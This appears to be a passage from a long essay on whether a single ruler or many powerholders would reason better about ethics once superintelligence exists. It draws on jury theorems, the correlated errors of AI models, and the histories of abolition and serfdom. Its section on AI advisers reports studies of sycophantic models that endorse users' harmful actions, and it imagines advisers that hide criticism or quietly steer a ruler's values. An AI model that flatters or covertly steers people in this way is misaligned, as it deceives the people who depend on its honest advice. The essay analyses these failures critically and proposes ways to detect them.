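Research on wealth has a similar record. An often-cited claim was that people of higher social class behave less ethically, partly because of their attitudes to greed. *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed on socioeconomic status* found no effect of class, alone or in combination with greed, in the last of its four attempts to reproduce this. *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that people of higher class are slightly more generous and cooperative on average.

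None of these experiments tests secure power in Herd's sense. The Swiss leaders were safe in one respect, because their followers couldn't identify or punish them, yet they still took more as their power grew. This counts somewhat against the idea that removing fear is enough. But the leaders wanted the money, made their decisions in a single session and then went back to being students. They also lacked an honest adviser and didn't have decades in which they might come to regret what they had done.

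The closest research compares secure power with power that people might lose. Jordan, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2011), in *Something to lose and nothing to gain*, found that people with unstable power took more risks than people with stable power, and traced the difference to stress. *On power and its corrupting effects* describes unhealthy cardiovascular responses in powerholders who may lose their position. Both findings support Herd's premise that insecurity affects rulers badly. Neither shows that secure people become kinder over the years, and no laboratory experiment could run long enough to test that.

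### An adviser that the ruler can replace

Herd's argument needs an AI that contradicts the ruler when he is wrong, but current systems often flatter their users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too agreeable. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 leading models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions roughly 50 percent more often than the humans did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. After talking to a flattering model about a personal conflict, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more inclined to use it again.

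Developers have made some progress in reducing sycophancy. In *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025), Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85 percent lower on its own sycophancy tests than an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.1. In a harder test, the new models continued real conversations that had already gone wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10 percent of the time, and the best of the three models did so 37 percent of the time. A ruler's conversation with his adviser might last for centuries, so correcting an established pattern of flattery would matter more than giving a frank first answer.

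Herd expects sycophancy to disappear before AI is capable of taking over the world, because a system that can't tell truth from flattery would be bad at strategy and invention. This plausibly shows that the system would know when the ruler was wrong, but not that it would tell him. A superintelligence aligned with his intentions might correctly infer that he would rather not hear the criticism, and keep quiet for that reason.

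The ruler wouldn't have to order this, either. He might try out several versions of each new adviser and keep the one he found most helpful to talk to. If people trust flattering models more, as Cheng and colleagues found, he would tend to pick the more flattering version each time. After twenty replacements, his adviser could be a flatterer. Bendahan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which powerful people tended to ignore advice, so even a frank adviser might have little influence.

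Rulers may also refuse to have such an adviser. cousin_it argues that they want yes-men, citing the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict it in any way. But a government that wants an AI never to refuse an order can still want accurate information from it. Generals who accept no vetoes from their intelligence officers still need to know where the enemy is. They have less practical need for an officer who tells them the war is unjust, so a ruler could easily end up with an adviser that is honest about facts but offers no moral criticism.

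An adviser that never lies could still steer the ruler by choosing what to raise. One might point out contradictions in his views and suggest ways to resolve them, which would push him towards a tidy ethical theory. Another might tell him, perhaps correctly, that he would be happier if he studied Confucianism or Christianity. Each could claim to be helping him reflect, yet he might end up with very different values depending on which one he had. Whoever trained the adviser would therefore have some influence over the future, possibly without intending to.

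One way to judge such a proposal is to ask who chooses the ruler's AI adviser and who can replace it. It is a good sign if people outside the ruling group can question the same system and compare its answers with the ones the rulers receive. A log of important decisions would also help if it recorded when the adviser objected and whether the ruler changed his mind. If objections became rarer while decisions grew more ambitious, or if the adviser was always replaced soon after an unwelcome answer, the rulers would probably have stopped learning.

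### When even a dictator would do well

Even with an honest adviser, a ruler who listens would still have to arrive at the right values and want to act on them. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to promote it. If so, even a global dictatorship could have a good chance of leading to a mostly-great future. A surprising number of people who read their drafts held this view.

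The motivation required, as MacAskill and Moorhouse conceive it, is a desire to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. A person with this desire would change course on finding that she had been wrong. Someone who wants to end poverty because she cares about poor people may keep working on it even after learning that something else matters more. Herd's ruler could be generous without any desire to do what is best in this sense.

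Today's broad agreement is weak evidence that people's values would converge. People agree on health, wealth and freedom partly because these are useful for almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of them, people who value pleasure and people who value the satisfaction of desires will start to want quite different lives. Social pressure also keeps people's stated views similar. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president announced a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A secure ruler would feel no such pressure and could follow his reasoning wherever it led. People have also done very little reflecting so far, so their views may still be close even if more reflection would move them far apart.

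Superintelligence would correct factual mistakes and obvious errors in reasoning, which would remove some moral disagreements. It would also let one person run billions of simulated reflections from different starting points. But people may not want to act on the results. Forethought gives the example of a man who buys his partner a birthday present even though he suspects that, after countless years of ethical reflection, he would spend the money on something else. Similarly, politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, but seldom whether it is mistaken. If the simulated reflections led to different conclusions, a ruler could choose the one he liked.

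MacAskill and Moorhouse think convergence is unlikely whether or not there are moral truths. If there are, the correct moral view would probably strike most people as strange, even alien. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that something is right automatically gives a person some motivation to do it. If it does, a ruler who suspected that the truth would lead him to give up his palaces would have a reason to avoid learning it. If it doesn't, he could learn the truth and carry on as before, like someone who accepts that he ought to give to charity and still doesn't.

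If there are no moral truths, a ruler would more easily be motivated to meet his own moral standard, but that standard might not match anyone else's. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians, and so wanted to maximize happiness, would have to agree on which experiences are happiest and which physical systems produce them most efficiently. They would also have to reflect in the same way, for instance by agreeing on how much weight to give their first intuitions and a theory's simplicity. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why they would agree on all of this, and when only a narrow range of outcomes is highly valuable, a small disagreement can lose most of the possible value.

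This argument is partly speculative, because nobody knows that the moral truth is alien. If it is close to ordinary kindness, a ruler would find it easier to accept and act on. The case against convergence is also weaker if a roughly decent view is good enough. Herd's ruler does best under these two assumptions. If they are false and people's reflections diverge, the future under a single ruler depends on where one person's thinking leads. If several thousand powerholders reflected separately, at least a few might reach better views.

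## Whether many powerholders would correct one another's thinking

Powerholders who argue with one another might reach better values than powerholders who each reflect alone. The classic case for this is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argues that anyone who silences an opinion assumes he can't be mistaken about it. The opinion may be true, or it may contain part of the truth that the accepted view leaves out. Even when the accepted view is entirely correct, people forget the reasons for it and stop acting on it if nobody challenges it. Mill gives the example of Christians who sincerely say they should sell what they have and give to the poor, but act on this only as far as is customary.

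Custom makes such failures hard to notice. Mill observes that people in every age and country find their own moral rules self-evident and see no need to give reasons for them. Argument alone may not change their minds, so he also wanted "experiments in living", in which some people try an unusual way of life and others see how it turns out. Owners of digital minds might ignore an essay that says people could live well without owning any, but they would find it harder to ignore a community that had prospered that way for fifty years. A single ruler could allow such communities too, but he could also close them whenever their results embarrassed him.

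Forethought applies similar reasoning to a world with superintelligence. Powerholders who are equals have no need to flatter each other, so they can challenge each other in ways that a ruler's dependants can't. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from going from one powerholder to between 10 and 100. Adding a second group with a different ideology would also help, so a coup by an AI laboratory and government officials together might lead to better reflection than a coup by either alone. But the powerholders must spend time together. If they each retreat among dependent friends and agreeable AI systems, they will reflect no better than isolated rulers would.

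A powerholder can also champion a rare moral view by using AI to develop the strongest version of it and then trying to persuade other powerholders. This would matter a great deal if almost everyone had overlooked some kind of moral good. For example, most powerholders might care mainly about conscious experience, while a few have noticed something else that the rest would value once they understood it. People without power could argue for the same view, but they might lack the AI labour to develop it, fear offending the powerful, or not be taken seriously.

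Forethought expects about 10,000 powerholders to be enough for most of the benefit from champions, because a few people would do the champions' work for every view at once. These "superreflectors" would tell their AI to make the best case for every known value system, invent millions of new ones, and look for insights that they and others would accept. Forethought guesses that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 powerholders would do this. If the rate is 1 in 10, a group of 22 has a 90 percent chance of including at least one superreflector. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, a group of 10,000 has a 63 percent chance, and a group of about 23,000 has a 90 percent chance.

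### When a majority is wiser than its members

A large group can decide well even if nobody in it persuades anybody else. The French mathematician Condorcet proved this in 1785 in his jury theorem. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states the theorem for an odd number of people who vote independently between two options, one of which is correct. If they are all equally likely to be right, and more likely to be right than wrong, then the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows and approaches certainty.

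If each voter has a 55 percent chance of being right, about 56 out of 101 voters will be right on average. That number typically varies by about five by chance, so the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. Out of 1,001 voters, about 551 will be right on average, and the number typically varies by only about 16, so the majority is right more than 99.9 percent of the time. If each voter has only a 45 percent chance of being right, a majority of 101 is right about 16 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 less than 0.1 percent of the time.

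The 45 percent case is a serious possibility for moral questions about beings who have no vote, such as animals or digital minds. Voters who profit from using these beings have a motive to believe that the beings' suffering doesn't matter, as slave owners did before abolition, so they will tend to err in the same direction. Some groups without a vote don't face this problem, such as children, whom most adults care about. The risk is greatest when voters would have to give up something valuable if the beings turned out to matter.

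On a question of this kind, a single ruler who is right 45 percent of the time would do far better than a majority that is almost never right, but he would have no such advantage over powerholders who each decide for their own share of resources. If 45 percent of them came to treat digital minds well, digital minds would do well in about 45 percent of the world, and the other powerholders could see how it was done. The other 55 percent would still mistreat theirs, which is terrible, but a single binding vote would probably have approved the mistreatment everywhere.

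The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this its main metaphysical assumption in *Jury Theorems*. If there is no moral truth and people would hold different values after reflection, no answer is right for all the voters, so the size of a majority is no evidence that it has found one.

Real voters seldom meet the other conditions either. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that competence and independence are hard to achieve together, because people usually become well informed by learning from the same evidence and experts. When these are misleading, most people are misled at once. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible, though they still think larger groups tend to be more reliable.

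### Diverse groups against able ones

Variety might also help people discover better options before they vote. Lu Hong and Scott Page tested this in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), using simple programs that searched a circle of 2,000 points. Each point had a random value between 0 and 100. A program had three step lengths, each between 1 and 12, and moved whenever one of its steps led to a higher value. When none did, another program in the group took over from the same point.

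Hong and Page found that a group of ten programs picked at random reached an average value of about 94.5, against 92.6 for a group of the ten that did best alone. The best programs tended to use similar steps, so they usually stopped at the same points and couldn't improve on one another's results.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem that supports the same conclusion. The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objects that the theorem's assumptions almost contain its conclusion. Under those assumptions, whenever one solver stops short of the best point, some other solver can find an improvement. A large enough random group will then include every solver it needs and always reach the best point. The group of "best" solvers is many copies of a single solver, who sometimes stops too early. Thompson also thinks the simulation shows the benefits of randomness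 rather than diversity. Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), found that the result depends on how randomly values are assigned to points. When nearby points have similar values, skill carries over from one problem to the next, and groups of experts can do better than random ones.

The result is also difficult to apply to morality. The programs all rank points by height, but people with different values often disagree about which of two futures is better. This kind of diversity should help powerholders who already share a standard, such as those who agree that suffering is bad and want to find out which beings can suffer. The result gives much less reason to think that people with opposed standards would end up with better ones.

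### When everyone asks the same adviser

Shared AI advice could remove most of the benefit of having many powerholders by making their errors correlated. If the errors of any two voters have a correlation of *r*, then *n* voters are equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. *Odds Law* (2026) derives this by finding the number of independent voters whose vote share would have the same variance. With a correlation of 0.1, a million voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones, and a second million would add almost nothing.

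A little shared advice is enough to produce a correlation of 0.1 between people's judgments. Suppose everyone has a 55 percent chance of being right, and so does an AI they all consult. Each person adopts the AI's answer on a random fraction *a* of questions and thinks independently about the rest. The correlation between any two people is then *a*², which is 0.1 when each person follows the AI just under a third of the time.

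Majority voting does even worse than the formula suggests. When the AI is wrong, just over two thirds of people still think for themselves, and 55 percent of those are right, which is only about 38 percent of everyone. The AI's answer therefore always wins, so a majority of a million people is right only as often as the AI, 55 percent of the time. Even if each person followed the AI on just one question in ten, only 49.5 percent of voters would be right when the AI was wrong, so the right answer would almost always lose in a population of a million.

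An adviser that was right 95 percent of the time would improve most people's answers, so they would have good reason to follow it. But if they all followed it, they would share its mistakes in the other 5 percent of cases and could no longer correct them by voting. On moral questions, we also have no agreed answers for checking the adviser's accuracy.

People could consult AI systems from different companies, but this helps only if those systems make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Human panels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same kinds of task. When all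 nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9 percent of the time, but independent judges would have been unanimously wrong in about 0.02 percent of such cases.

Better models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice among the three wrong answers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

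The forecasting figures are more dramatic but harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gave three models 568 questions about future events and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 in human crowds. Part of this comes from how Spiro measured errors, because two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without influencing each other. Spiro found no sign that human forecasters had absorbed the models' mistakes, but the test had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

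Few studies have measured how similar models are on moral questions. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models give more weight than American adults do to the moral concerns typical of liberals, and that more capable models differ more from the public. It also found consistent differences between companies' models, so some variety remains. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon and Centa Strahovnik, 2026) tested models on 500 moral cases and found that they often gave the same verdict as most people, but for different reasons. If people adopted the models' reasons, they might not notice any change until a new kind of case came up.

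The best-known claim that different AI models give similar answers to open-ended requests comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which gave 25 models 100 such requests and scored how similar their answers were. Answers from different models to the same request scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average, while answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

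Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, tested newer models and found that 80 percent of their answers still used the river. But they also found that two answers to the same request typically have a similarity score of about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, so high scores are weaker evidence of sameness than they seem. The effect was smaller than the original comparison suggested, and nobody has yet measured how often people would choose the river. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises a similar problem for studies of shared mistakes, since models can fail together because some questions are hard. Kohli allowed for question difficulty and found that most of the correlation remained.

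Even good advisers should disagree fairly often if they are independent. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90 percent of the time, at least two will dissent from the rest about 61 percent of the time, even though the majority is almost always right. If powerholders hardly ever split on difficult questions, shared advice is a likely cause, though a good argument may also have persuaded them all. One way to check is to have some of them write down their answers and reasons before they consult any AI, and see how much of their disagreement disappears afterwards.

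### Whether one ruler could order up the disagreement

A defender of concentrated control can reply that a single ruler doesn't need other powerholders to challenge him. He could order his AI to argue for every known moral view and to tell him about any argument he would accept on reflection. Forethought accepts that a superreflector would gain everything that champions of rare views could offer, and more. If the ruler is a superreflector, the case for having such champions largely disappears.

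But perhaps few rulers would give the order. Forethought itself guesses that a randomly chosen ruler has at most a 10 percent chance of being a superreflector, and perhaps only 0.01 percent. A competition that rewards certainty and ambition could reduce that chance further. The AI would also have to invent views that differ in substance. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for more original metaphors in several ways. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48 percent of the answers they could classify to about 35 percent. The number of distinct ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. This is only weak evidence against the reply, because metaphors are a poor stand-in for moral theories and a superintelligence might be far more inventive.

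Another objection comes from Mill, who thought that people need to hear arguments from those who actually believe them and defend them in earnest. *We are incredibly homogenous*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that its own movement can't replace philosophical diversity with a community of utilitarians who each try to keep every viewpoint in mind. An AI might argue for a view as skilfully as any believer, but it would stop when the ruler told it to. A believer with her own resources could keep developing the view after the ruler had lost interest, and could live by it where others would see the results. The ruler could give his AI advocates the same freedom by granting them resources he could never take back, but he would then no longer be the only powerholder.

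## What history shows about moral progress under central and divided power

Absolute rulers and divided parliaments have each ended some cruel institutions and kept others going for centuries. Their records offer a check on theories about how powerholders would reflect. But a fair comparison needs a way to recognise moral progress that doesn't assume present values are right. People today got their values from the history they are judging, as Forethought points out, so they will naturally conclude that it moved in the right direction.

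People with other standards would judge this history differently. A total utilitarian, who wants the most total wellbeing across everyone who ever lives, might see the decline in family size since 1800 as an enormous loss. Forethought estimates that more than a billion people would live in the United States today if its fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman.

In *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2013) asks how we can know that people learned something when they turned against slavery, and she answers by looking at how they changed their minds. As she explains in Examining Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), a blinded drug trial deserves more trust than a doctor's impression because it removes wishful thinking, even though its result may still be false. A moral belief likewise deserves more trust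 if people reach it after correcting a known bias. Anderson is most concerned about the bias of powerful people, who assume that everyone accepts the rules they have made for their own benefit.

Slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. Yet slaves kept escaping north, and there was no stream of free workers going south to ask for enslavement. This counts against the slaveholders' claim by their own standard, the slaves' happiness, and settles the issue without a complete theory of morality. Project Animal Freedom's *Moral Progress* summarises the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams's view that progress is "local" in this way and needs no final destination.

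Anderson's test slightly favours divided power, because hearing the people affected counts towards progress, and a single ruler can more easily avoid hearing them. A decree that frees people without consulting them can still count as progress if they refuse to return to their former status.

Even with a good test, the evidence is thin. Only a few large states abolished slavery or serfdom in the nineteenth century, and they watched and pressured one another, so they are not independent trials. A society that already respects ordinary people is also more likely to give them votes, so its later good conduct may come from that respect rather than from the votes. And we mostly remember the movements that won, while other reformers who were just as certain are now forgotten or remembered with embarrassment.

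### Britain: dissenters, petitions and a navy

The historian Christopher Leslie Brown wrote *Moral Capital* to explain why a British movement against the slave trade arose in the late 1780s and not earlier. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he describes how many people had long thought slavery wrong but did nothing because they accepted it as how the world worked, so ignorance doesn't explain the delay. The trade was also flourishing, not declining, when the movement began.

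Brown attributes this to the American Revolution, which split the political elite. Before then, slavery benefited everyone in the empire except the enslaved, so nobody powerful had a reason to bring it up. Once Britain and its colonies quarrelled, American patriots blamed British slave merchants and the British blamed American planters. Neither side did much about slavery at first, but it had become a political issue.

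The Quakers were ready to use this opportunity. They had owned slaves since they first arrived in the Americas. But they had no fixed theology and made more room for dissenters than other churches did, so members who thought slaveholding un-Quaker could win the others over. At first they wanted only to keep their own community pure. According to Cambridge Papers' *The Abolition of the Slave Trade*, most of the twelve men who formed the abolition committee in London on 22 May 1787 were Quakers. They recruited William Wilberforce to lead the campaign in the House of Commons.

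The campaign then needed people with more influence than a small sect. In *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, Figueroa and Fouka (2023) compared 9,134 parishes using about 12,000 petitions that towns sent to Parliament between 1788 and 1833. To isolate the effect of industry, they used coal deposits and fifteenth-century water mills, which predict where factories later grew but are unlikely to reflect opinions about slavery. They found that industrialising parishes petitioned more. By 1833, an estimated 20 percent of British men over 15 had signed a petition.

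Manufacturers had little to lose from abolition. Among members of Parliament, 30 percent of those with merchant interests had links to slave ownership, compared with 15 percent of the gentry, 7 percent of those with titles and just one manufacturer. Financial interests don't fully explain support for abolition, since titled members had few such links and still gave it no extra support. Figueroa and Fouka also counted moral words in speeches and found that manufacturers spoke more about harm and fairness and less about loyalty and authority. This evidence is weaker because their dictionary of moral words is modern. But the main finding fits Brown's account that abolition advanced when people who disliked slavery and didn't depend on it for income gained power.

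Anderson puts more weight on public confrontation. She opens a lecture on abolition with John Newton, who wrote "Amazing Grace". According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, Newton was deeply religious while he captained slave ships, but had no scruples about the trade until abolitionists seriously challenged it. The Marquis de Condorcet, who proved the jury theorem, was a committed opponent of slavery but still biased. He wanted women to have equal rights at once, but would have kept most slaves in bondage for decades to spare the economy and slave owners.

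The British case only partly supports Anderson's view that the victims must take part. Brown concedes that none of the abolitionists really asked enslaved people what they wanted, and that nearly all expected them to go on working much as before. But tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica rebelled at the end of 1831, and Parliament voted for emancipation within two years. Kwame Anthony Appiah offers another explanation (discussed in the New York Review of Books). He argues that Britain gave up slavery, as it gave up duelling, because people's idea of honour changed.

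A central authority enforced abolition. Caribbean slaveholders resisted milder reforms, and in 1833 Parliament overruled them. It paid the owners £20 million, around 40 percent of a year's government spending, and gave the enslaved nothing. Abroad, Britain used its navy and diplomats against other countries' slave traders. In 1850, British warships entered Brazilian harbours to seize slave ships, and Brazil banned the trade within months. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) that about 5,000 Britons died in the sixty-year campaign and that it cost nearly 2 percent of national income a year.

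Brown even claims that no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or force. Haiti is a clear exception, since its enslaved people freed themselves in a war that began in 1791. Denmark is a partial exception. Its absolute monarchy decided in 1792 to ban the slave trade from 1803, four years before Britain's ban, though its ministers expected Britain to act soon. Still, British power made the ban on the trade nearly universal. Britain's navy had protected British slave ships until 1807, so what it enforced depended on which side had won the debate in Britain.

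### Russia: freedom by decree

The end of Russian serfdom is the best historical example of the good a single ruler can do. Tsar Alexander II warned Moscow's nobles in 1856 that if the state didn't abolish serfdom, the serfs would eventually do it themselves, and he ended it in 1861 without needing petitions. He freed more than 20 million people, about five times as many as the United States freed in 1865, without a civil war.

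*The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* (Markevich and Zhuravskaya, 2017) compares provinces with many serfs and provinces with few, before and after the reform. In an average province, abolition raised the grain harvested per unit of seed by 16.5 percent and industrial output by 48 percent. Army draftees from private estates who were born after emancipation were 1.35 centimetres taller, a sign that they had eaten better as children. In the published version, Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2018) call these gains a significant but partial catch-up with the provinces that had relied on free labour.

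The decree came late, however. Alexander I had considered freeing the serfs in 1820, and Markevich and Zhuravskaya calculate that Russia would have been about 50 percent richer by 1913 if he had. The figure rests on strong assumptions, but the serfs certainly remained other people's property for another 41 years. The tsars had reason to hesitate, since nobles had murdered Paul I in 1801, partly because he had tried to guarantee serfs a minimum of land (Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen, 2015, *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?*). Alexander II finally acted because of defeat in the Crimean War and the fear of a peasant revolt. Moral conviction may have played some part, though he and his father had both kept serfdom in place while considering American slavery inhumane (Lynch, *The Emancipation of the Russian Serfs, 1861*).

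Alexander also had to rely on the nobles to carry out the reform. Landlords drafted the charters that fixed how much land peasants got and what they owed for it. Of the 73,195 charters in effect at the start of 1863, peasants had refused or failed to sign about half. Those who bought their land faced 49 years of payments to the state. These payments ended only after the revolution of 1905. Finkel and colleagues compared former serfs with peasants on state land, who had gained their freedom earlier, and found that unrest among former serfs rose sharply after the reform, which was meant to prevent it.

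Freed people had to fight over the terms of their freedom under other kinds of government too. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) argues that their resistance to the working conditions they were offered in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States shaped how people came to understand freedom. Freed serfs in Russia had no parliament to appeal to, and a new tsar could reverse his predecessor's policies without anyone's consent. In 1889, Alexander III undid part of his father's legal reforms by putting peasants back under the supervision of local nobles.

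### The United States: local freedom to do wrong

The American Constitution left slavery to the states, and by 1860 Southerners enslaved nearly four million people. The same division of power also protected slavery's critics. Frederick Douglass escaped from Maryland in 1838 and later ran an abolitionist newspaper in New York State, where Maryland's authorities had no power to stop him. He gave his readers a first-hand account of slavery, the kind of evidence Anderson thinks moral inquiry needs.

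American slaveholders used the central government to protect slavery for as long as they had enough power over it. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required officials and citizens in free states to help return people who had escaped, and Northern states invoked states' rights to resist it. Slavery ended only after at least 620,000 soldiers had died in the Civil War and the winning side had amended the Constitution.

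Federal troops stopped protecting Black voters in the South in 1877, and Southern governments then took away most of Black people's rights. Local autonomy let this continue for generations. In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), Gerald Rosenberg reports that ten years after the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, only 1.2 percent of Black children in the South attended school with white children. After Congress threatened to withhold money from segregated schools and federal officials began to enforce the law, the share reached 91 percent by 1972–73. Black voter registration in Mississippi rose from about 7 percent to about 60 percent within a few years of the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

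The federal government acted under pressure. Anderson observes in Examining Ethics that Southern segregationists were happy to keep talking indefinitely, and that boycotts, strikes and televised violence made the status quo too hard to maintain. Activists could also bypass Southern governments and appeal to Northern voters, who had their own representatives in Congress. The central government was strong enough to overrule the states, and outsiders could influence it through elections.

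Divided societies have also embraced terrible ideas in the name of progress. Divided power didn't prevent forced sterilisation, but it left some places where people could avoid it. More than 30 American states passed laws that allowed doctors to sterilise people they considered unfit, and the Supreme Court approved the practice in 1927. Doctors sterilised over 60,000 people under these laws. But the states acted unevenly, some never passed such a law, and in Britain the House of Commons rejected a sterilisation bill in 1931. Germany's dictatorship began sterilising people later, in 1934, but had sterilised about 400,000 by 1945, from a smaller population. The regime went on to murder disabled people.

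### Whether a divided Europe sheltered dissent

In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), Joel Mokyr similarly argues that early modern Europe combined many rival states with a single community of scholars who wrote to one another across borders. A thinker who offended one government could move to another and keep his readers. Pierre Bayle left France for Rotterdam in 1681, and John Locke fled England for the Dutch Republic in 1683. Both went on to publish famous defences of religious toleration. Walter Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019) traces this opportunity to move to the fact that no later ruler rebuilt an empire on the Roman scale.

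Both books mainly explain economic and intellectual growth, so they support claims about morality only indirectly. The Dutch Republic shows how far morality can lag behind such growth. It sheltered Bayle and Locke while its merchants sold enslaved Africans, and the Netherlands ended slavery in its Caribbean colonies only in 1863, thirty years after Britain passed its abolition law. Competition for colonies and trade gave each state a reason to take part in slavery. Rivalry between states also killed millions in the Thirty Years' War.

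Division can't have been enough by itself, since India also had many rival states for long periods without the same results. An empire could also shelter people, as the Ottoman Empire did for many of the Jews Spain expelled in 1492. It helped them that Spain's rulers didn't govern the place they fled to. Thirty governments that all agreed to return each other's dissidents would offer no such protection, however much they differed in other ways.

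### Regime type in numbers

In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Amartya Sen argues that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine, because a free press reports hunger early and governments that ignore it lose elections. He contrasts India after independence with China, where a famine killed perhaps 30 million people between 1958 and 1961. Local officials had exaggerated their harvests so badly that, according to Sen, the central authorities believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did.

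Sen's evidence is a list of cases, and critics dispute several of them. Olivier Rubin, in *The Merits of Democracy in Famine Protection* (2009), examines hunger under elected governments in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Whether these cases refute Sen depends on how many deaths make a famine and how well a democracy must function for his claim to apply. Sen also recognized that voters can ignore slower suffering. He and Jean Drèze calculated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that India's ordinary death rate, which was higher than China's, caused about as many extra deaths every eight years as China's famine had caused in total.

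Barbara Harff's *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003) examines 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, 35 of which led to genocide or political mass murder. Autocracies were about three and a half times as likely as democracies to have this outcome. The study covers only states already in crisis and leaves out earlier colonial killing. Democracies protect the people they count as members, but not always others. In *The Dark Side of Democracy* (2005), Michael Mann argues that settlers in North America and Australia often treated native peoples worse where they governed themselves than where a distant imperial government restrained them.

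The history of women's rights gives mixed evidence about both central and divided power. Swiss men voted two to one against women's suffrage in 1959 and accepted it only in 1971. The canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden held out until 1990, when the federal court overruled it. The Soviet Union changed its policies much faster, but in both directions. It legalised abortion in 1920 and banned it again in 1936, when Stalin wanted more births. In the United States, states gave women the vote at different times, and Grant Miller's *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008) uses those differences to measure the effect of suffrage. Soon after women could vote, politicians responded to their greater concern about preventable deaths by spending more on local public health, and child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent.

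The World Values Survey, which has questioned people in many countries since 1981, points to a broader trend. According to Forethought's summary, as societies become industrial and then post-industrial, they tend to move away from tradition and survival concerns and towards secular values and self-expression. These values are more common in democracies, but Sirianne Dahlum and Carl Henrik Knutsen (2017), in *Democracy by Demand?*, found no solid evidence that they make a country more democratic. Wealth may encourage both these values and democracy.

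Countries that become democratic do not always stay that way. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, and 74 percent of the world's population lives in the autocracies. Democracy is declining in 44 countries and improving in 18. The level of democracy for the average person is about what it was in 1978. The United States has declined especially fast. Its democracy score fell 24 percent in a year, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches Western democracies with US decline unprecedented*, and its rank dropped from 20th to 51st of 179 countries.

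These scores depend heavily on expert judgement. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective signs, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. Their data end before the recent American changes, though Nord and colleagues still judge American elections to be stable. Re: Russia reports that Staffan Lindberg, who founded the institute behind the scores, considers the current decline slower and usually less violent than those of the twentieth century. But the score for the American legislature's power to restrain the president fell by a third in 2025 without any change to the written constitution, so anyone who judges a proposed distribution of power should ask what would keep it distributed.

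### Factory farming

The treatment of animals is the hardest case for defenders of divided power to explain. Factory farms didn't exist in 1900, and by 2025 they were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year, as Forethought notes. They spread first in rich democracies with a free press, active churches and many moral philosophers. If open argument reliably corrected moral mistakes, these societies should have noticed this one.

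Many of their citizens did notice. Brown compares eating meat to slavery before abolition, saying that most people know it is cruel but do it anyway because everyone does. Animals can't petition or strike, unlike the people who profit from farming them. Nearly everyone else eats animal products, so no large group has growing power and nothing to lose, as Britain's manufacturers did.

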